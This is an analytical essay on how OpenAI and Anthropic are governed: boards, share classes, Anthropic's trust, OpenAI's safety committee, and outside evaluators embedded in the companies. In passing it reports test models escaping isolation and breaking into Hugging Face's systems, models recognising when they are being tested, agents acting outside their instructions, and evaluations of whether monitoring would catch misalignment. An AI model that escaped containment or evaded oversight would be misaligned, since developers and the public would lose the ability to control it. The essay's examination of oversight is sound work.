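In Hart and Moore's example, a yacht's owner has power over a chef because the chef needs the yacht to serve a tycoon. OpenAI's board had the same kind of legal control over the company, but much of the company's value lay in the skills of people who could leave and in technology that Microsoft already had the right to use.

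The directors won some concessions in exchange for reinstating Altman. Altman and Brockman agreed to return without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

### Was it about safety?

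The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's removal, and that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". If this is right, the episode tested whether the board could dismiss a chief executive, but it provides little evidence about whether the board could have put safety ahead of profit.

Some of those involved give a different account. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents for the board, accusing Altman of misleading executives and directors, particularly about safety. According to the magazine, the investigation produced no written report,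 so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed this material.

Toner and Sutskever had an interest in defending their decision, and the board that received WilmerHale's findings had taken office under the deal that brought Altman back. I think the two accounts are closer than they look, because a director who can't rely on what the chief executive says about safety has both a trust problem and a safety problem.

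### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's costs kept growing faster than its revenue. Garfinkle (2026) summarises leaked accounts for 2025, which show revenue of about $13 billion, up from $3.7 billion the year before. Costs came to about $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of almost $21 billion.

In December 2024, OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had expected and that investors providing this much wanted conventional shares. It proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would own shares and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quoted this description with some alarm.

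Two state attorneys general scrutinized the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state where OpenAI is based. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

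Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The office has an interest in taking credit, but the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has also said the officials' involvement helped strengthen its governance.

The attorneys general had a say because of their legal authority, which makes them an exception to the rule that companies share control in return for investment. OpenAI's need for money probably made that authority more effective. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from SoftBank depended on completing the conversion. Sherwood News puts the amount at risk at $20 billion, and the estimate mentioned earlier was $10 billion. Even at the lowest figure, a long court fight with either state would have been very expensive. The deadline that helped Microsoft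 negotiate good terms for its consent would also have helped the attorneys general.

### What the nonprofit gave up in October 2025

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and all its owners now hold ordinary stock with no cap on profits. The investor in the earlier example would keep the whole $3 billion, and the foundation would get only what its own shares earned.

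The foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire stock later, which OpenAI says will bring it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

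Some critics thought 26% was too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a claim to everything above the caps, which could have been worth trillions if OpenAI built AGI. The value of that claim depends on how likely such success was, which nobody can estimate with confidence. But the foundation gained money it could spend much sooner, which even Not For Private Gain counts as an improvement.

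### Who can do what now

The attorneys general agreed not to object on a list of conditions. Delaware published its list in the October statement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains similar terms in more detail. Together with OpenAI's own release procedure, they divide the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
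| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation's board alone | Lasts while the foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N |
| Removing the company's directors | The foundation's board | The memorandum does not call this power "sole" |
| Releasing a model in the ordinary way | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards |
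| Halting a release or requiring safeguards | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Applies even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds |
| Changing the company's mission or selling its material assets | The company, with the foundation's written approval | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of mission or of control |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The foundation's board | Nothing in the memorandum forbids it |

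The release procedure comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. Normally, Altman or someone he chooses decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can block the release.

On safety and security issues, the conditions are stricter than ordinary PBC law. OpenAI's directors must judge these issues by the mission alone, without regard to stockholders' returns, rather than balancing profit against other interests. But many decisions involve both safety and money. If OpenAI shortens its testing because a competitor is about to launch a model, its directors could call this a matter of timing or a matter of safety. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it decides which decisions count as safety issues.

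Outsiders also don't know exactly how the committee's power works. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a contract between the foundation and the company. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. The contract may require the committee to approve every important release, or only allow it to intervene.

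Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back. He didn't say which models the committee had delayed, and the public record doesn't show whether the delays were expensive.

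Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. It is unlikely to make 700 people threaten to resign, so the committee may find its power easier to use than the 2023 board found its own. It would be harder to impose a long delay on an important product while a competitor was taking OpenAI's customers.

Power over releases also does little about dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could find no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

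### How independent is the foundation?

The foundation's board supervises the company's board, but the two have mostly the same members, so most of the foundation's directors would be judging their own conduct if they concluded that the company's board had failed. Taylor chairs both boards, and at the time of the conversion, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

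The states set conditions to address this. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but he may not become a director himself. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in the duties of each. The states also required the foundation to add, within a year of the conversion, a second director who serves only on its board.

OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a non-profit alignment research centre and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He keeps the government job, where he takes no part in model evaluations or anything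 related to OpenAI.

Christiano's appointment fits Delaware's condition, which requires at least two foundation-only directors, including the committee's chair. California's condition refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit. If that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, he doesn't qualify. This looks like a technicality, since the aim was presumably to have another director without a duty to the company's stockholders.

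Christiano knows the technical problems well and could be hard to mislead about them. But he and Kolter are a minority on a board whose other members also serve the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide which directors qualify as independent.

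The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". It is reasonable for the researchers to work at the company, which has the models, but a committee without its own staff has to get most of its information from the people it supervises.

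Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen took the harshest view, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony has since provided a little such evidence. Ellen Aprill, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she worries about the overlapping boards, and said of their members that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

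### A smaller share of a more valuable company

The foundation has its own reason to care about profits, because almost all its wealth is in OpenAI's stock. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, since the foundation will have more to give away as the company grows. But holding back a profitable model could also shrink the foundation's budget for curing diseases or making society more resilient to AI, so its directors could honestly believe that releasing the model would serve the mission better.

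The 26% stake dates from October 2025. News reports still repeat the figure, but OpenAI has since sold new shares to other investors. The VC Corner describes a leaked ownership table from 2026 with $122 billion of new commitments at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the new investors would own about 14% of the company and everyone else's share would shrink by the same proportion. The foundation would be left with roughly:

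0.26 × (1 − 122/852) = 22%

At that valuation, 22% is worth about $190 billion, which fits the nearly $200 billion that Not For Private Gain gave in September. This is only an estimate, since the leaked table is labeled as a reconstruction, not an official disclosure.

The foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it keeps formal control even if dilution shrinks its claim on the profits. But employees and investors have more at stake than when they opposed the board in 2023. The company was worth $86 billion then and about ten times as much by the spring of 2026, so a board that tried something similar would probably face even stronger resistance.

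### The stock-market filing

OpenAI took its first formal step towards selling shares to the public on 8 June 2026, when it announced a confidential filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Friar, its finance chief, had said in April that going public was attractive because public markets are much bigger than private ones, which matters to a company that believes it needs more computing power than its competitors.

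The IPO date has since moved back. By the end of June OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027, and Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest reported date is the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

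Meanwhile, OpenAI is finding it unusually difficult to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by the start of December it had lowered this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites the same newspaper as reporting an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. At that rate, even the full $20 billion would cover less than five months of losses.

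A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control. OpenAI could sell ordinary shares that carry no right to elect directors, and it would generally need the foundation's written approval to create shares that do. But if investors insisted, the foundation could agree to weaken its own rights after giving California 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

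Outsiders would probably learn more about these arrangements if OpenAI sold shares to the public. It would have to publish a prospectus describing who controls the company, and investors would want to know when a committee they can't elect is allowed to stop it from selling a product.

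## Anthropic: a trust, founders' votes and public investors

Anthropic has already had to publish such details because it went public first. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Like OpenAI, it needed enormous sums for computing but did not want its investors to run the company, so it divided votes and claims on profits among five classes of stock.

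### The five classes of stock

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
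| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes, the same as Class A |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, except the trust's four directors. Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of this vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding this percentage to the trust's power, because they apply to different votes.

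Class E stock gives employees a vote on specified protections in the company's structure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses the stock. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the new owners could vote, but all Class A holders together would still have only 49.9% of the vote.

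### Electing the board

Suppose the founders back candidates for the three board seats decided by the general vote, and every other shareholder opposes them. The Class F share alone gives each candidate 50.1%, enough to win. The trust fills the other four seats without asking the shareholders, so the founders have chosen three directors, the trustees four and the public investors none. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

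Investors had slightly more power when Anthropic was private. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The listing replaced the investors' separate seat with one that the founders can fill.

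The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. This left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For several months, therefore, the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats also has an additional approval requirement, so the trustees may not be completely free to fill it.

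Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single shareholder, the trust, can elect most of the board. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explains that this lets the company opt out of some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Those rules normally protect outside shareholders from a dominant owner. The trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits, so it has little to gain from taking advantage of the other shareholders.

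### How the trust developed

Anthropic created Class T in May 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It wanted its directors to balance profit against its public purpose when a decision's consequences would, in Anthropic's words, "reach far beyond Anthropic". The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Under the charter, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Raising money could therefore bring the trust's majority closer, although new investment normally strengthens investors. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

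The trust has room for five trustees and had four at the time of the listing. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in mid-2026. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

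Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. When a seat opens, the remaining trustees fill it by majority vote. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board beforehand, and Anthropic says they consult the company.

The fifth seat has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Even with the ban on owning shares, a trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a financial interest. There is no sign that Cuéllar had been lenient towards Anthropic.

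Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this. Anthropic's 2023 description put AI safety first among the expertise trustees should have, but none of the current four is known mainly for work on it. They may still be good at choosing directors, which is their main task.

The trustees can also try to persuade Anthropic's leaders, whom they advise on important decisions. Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report ends with a commentary by the trust. The charter in force before the listing required the company to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops presumes this notice was meant to give the trust's directors time to stop a step the trustees disliked.

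### Can anyone overrule the trust?

AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected early on that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. The terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement alongside its prospectus.

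Suppose that the founders wanted to take away one of the trust's four seats. They would easily win an ordinary shareholder vote. Besides Class F, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the company in Class N. On a rough estimate, the founders' 1.7 billion shares are therefore about 14% of Class A, which gives them a total of:

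50.1% + (0.14 × 49.9%) = 57%

Even if the change needed two-thirds of the general vote, they would need little more than a fifth of the other Class A votes. Employees probably own many of those shares, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

But a general vote may not be enough to dismantle the trust. Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops found nothing in that charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any way to dismantle it must be in the trust agreement.

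Mowshowitz read the October prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. Both can be right if the founders and employees are two of those parties and their votes can replace the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz's list of takeaways doesn't give the percentages, so this conclusion is better treated as one informed reader's interpretation than as a settled rule.

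Class E makes this reading more plausible, because Anthropic would have little reason to create a special employee vote unless it could affect something important. The vote might also protect the trust, since the founders couldn't weaken the trust alone if the employees had to agree. Public investors can do even less, because the founders can defeat any proposal that needs a majority of the general vote.

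### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders' control depends on agreement among them. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold the Class F share with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. While all seven remain, four of them must agree on how to vote it. If they can't, the share's votes follow the split among the Class A shares.

For example, suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one is undecided, while Class A holders vote 70% against. The Class F share's votes are split the same way, so the merger fails by 70 to 30. Public investors have real influence when the founders are divided, though the founders' own Class A shares count towards the Class A vote.

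As founders leave, fewer people control the same 50.1%. If only three are left, two can decide how to use it. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, but Class T does not expire, so the trust would still elect four directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

Founders keep their say when they sell or donate their ordinary shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still take part in the controlling vote. That founder would lose little money from a bad business decision, and might also find it easier to accept a lower profit for the sake of safety.

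### Raising money without sharing control

The founders needed a special share because together they held only about 10% of the company at the time of the filing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, so if every share had carried one vote, either company could have outvoted all seven founders combined. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had not had such votes before.

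The listing raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. That included $26 billion from a private sale of Class N shares to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker Broadcom. Those shares gave the seven companies no general vote. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount.

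Hart's theory suggests that investors should want votes, but Anthropic's investors accepted few or none, probably because so many people wanted the shares. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In May it raised $65 billion privately, and Fortune (2026) described demand for that round as relentless. Unequal votes are also common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, cited by Lichtenberg.

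The business partners also need votes less, because most of them sell Anthropic computing capacity or chips under contracts with their own protections. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on equipment. The debt carries 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

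Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than any supplier's rights. The company has promised to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The money from the listing covers that year's payments but only 13% of the total. Anthropic will have to earn or raise the rest, so its directors will feel commercial pressure even though the financiers can't vote them out.

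Anthropic has also separated money from votes in its charitable giving. In October it put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to charities and may help people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs to it. The fund holds Class N shares, so its beneficiaries could become much better off without gaining any say over the technology that affected them.

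The trust does not fit the rule that companies share control in return for investment, because the trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors without having put money into the company. The founders' convictions better explain the arrangement, although the founders gave up only some of their control and kept the general vote for themselves.

### Too little power or too much?

Critics have questioned the trust's independence because the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees now choose their own successors, which reduces the founders' direct influence. But people tend to appoint others who think as they do, so the founders' early choices could shape the trust long after the first trustees leave.

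It is also unclear who decides whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. Frazier has not seen an explicit requirement that managers defer to the board, and according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to instruct the chief executive. The model might already be public by then. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly.

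The *Wall Street Journal* report says the trust can block important decisions, so it may have a veto over some corporate steps, which is different from approving each model. Its power is broader than the OpenAI committee's, since directors it has chosen could form a majority and dismiss the chief executive. Those directors could then face the same resistance that OpenAI's board met in 2023.

Others object that the founders have too much power. Kahn reports that critics complain public shareholders will have little say over the company's strategy. Founders who can't be outvoted are free to ignore demands for quick profits, which is the usual defence of this arrangement, but they can also ignore shareholders who think the company is taking too many risks.

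Jesse Fried, a law professor, has the opposite worry, that directors who protect a mission may answer to nobody. His example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several US states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Fried told Fortune (2026) that Unilever had made "an ill-considered arrangement" in which the directors could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

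At Anthropic, this complaint applies more to the trustees than to the directors. The trust can remove the directors it elects, but only the other trustees decide whether a trustee serves another year. Larger shareholders can still sue over how the directors balance their duties, a weak remedy that Delaware law gives them in a public benefit corporation. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares are enough to sue.

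Anthropic's investors also knew about the trust before they bought shares, and could have paid less or declined to invest. A mission director whom shareholders could easily dismiss would do little to protect the mission from them. Fried's argument is strongest where the trustees make an expensive mistake that does nothing for the mission, because shareholders would then lose money without being able to replace the trustees.

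How serious each complaint is depends partly on whether Mowshowitz is right. If the founders and employees can change the trust's powers, they can restrain the trustees, but they are also insiders who own stock. These insiders would have the strongest financial reason to act together if the trust's directors held back a very profitable model.

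## Outside evaluators, regulators and courts: who can inspect and who can enforce

The directors of OpenAI's foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's trust get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to oversee. In autumn 2026 both companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company on agreed terms. They see far more than a shareholder or customer, but they can't order the company to change anything. Judges and attorneys general can order changes, but they usually know much less about what the company is doing.

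Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it says such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

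### What METR can see at Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic named the first team, six staff from METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced models. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

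The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

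Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each of which has a specific task:

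| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its behaviour | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
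| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask the evaluators to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access when asked, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

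Conversations with employees are more restricted than at Anthropic. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before a substantive discussion. Under a further condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

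Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that employees can point out what the evaluators are missing, and also objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

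Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can raise disputes over access or redactions with it. This may matter more than the terms on Slack. The committee can stop a release, which none of the four evaluators can do, and the findings give this part-time committee some evidence that managers haven't filtered. That evidence still depends on OpenAI giving access to its models.

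### Why companies invite inspectors

Customers and investors can't check an AI company's safety claims, and they know the company profits from making them. An outside assessment helps the company win their trust only if they believe the assessor would have published bad news. Giving up editorial control therefore makes the assessment more valuable to the company, much as a monopolist in Farrell and Gallini's model gains by letting in a competitor.

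Anthropic's October 2026 announcement about METR came 11 days before it filed its prospectus. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic was under pressure to assure investors that safety problems would not disrupt the listing, and that its presentation to them that week devoted a lot of space to safety measures. Governments and the public were also alarmed by a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions. Amodei made his September promise in the middle of these incidents, so the listing can't be the whole explanation.

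Companies also have commercial reasons for limiting evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once.

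It is hard to protect secrets without hiding risks, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and evidence of a risk. For example, a developer's training method may be its main advantage over competitors and also the reason its model learned to deceive. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive.

The timing of a report also matters, because a bad one the day before a launch could force a company to choose between postponing the launch and an embarrassing release, while the same report two months later would probably do much less damage. There is no sign so far that OpenAI has used its right to request delays in publication to avoid this problem, and a short delay can be reasonable if it gives the company time to fix a security hole.

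### Who pays the evaluator

Financial auditors have long had the awkward job of judging the companies that pay them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR avoids this by accepting no payment for its assessments, although companies provide access and the tokens it uses to run their models. It takes no donations from AI companies or their staff and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

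Accenture is paid. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's work is different, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

Unpaid evaluators can still be too close to the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR staff. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

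This last objection is hard to answer. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can remove the people examining it. It would then have to explain the decision to customers and investors whom it has told about METR, which makes the arrangement more stable than Gyges suggests, at least while people are paying attention.

### METR's findings and the missing evidence

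METR conducted its 20 October review under older and weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

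Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, Anthropic's conclusion might not hold for a more capable model.

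The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers could learn from METR that the monitoring had a weakness, but not how serious it was.

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

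The details matter because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as an early warning of danger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

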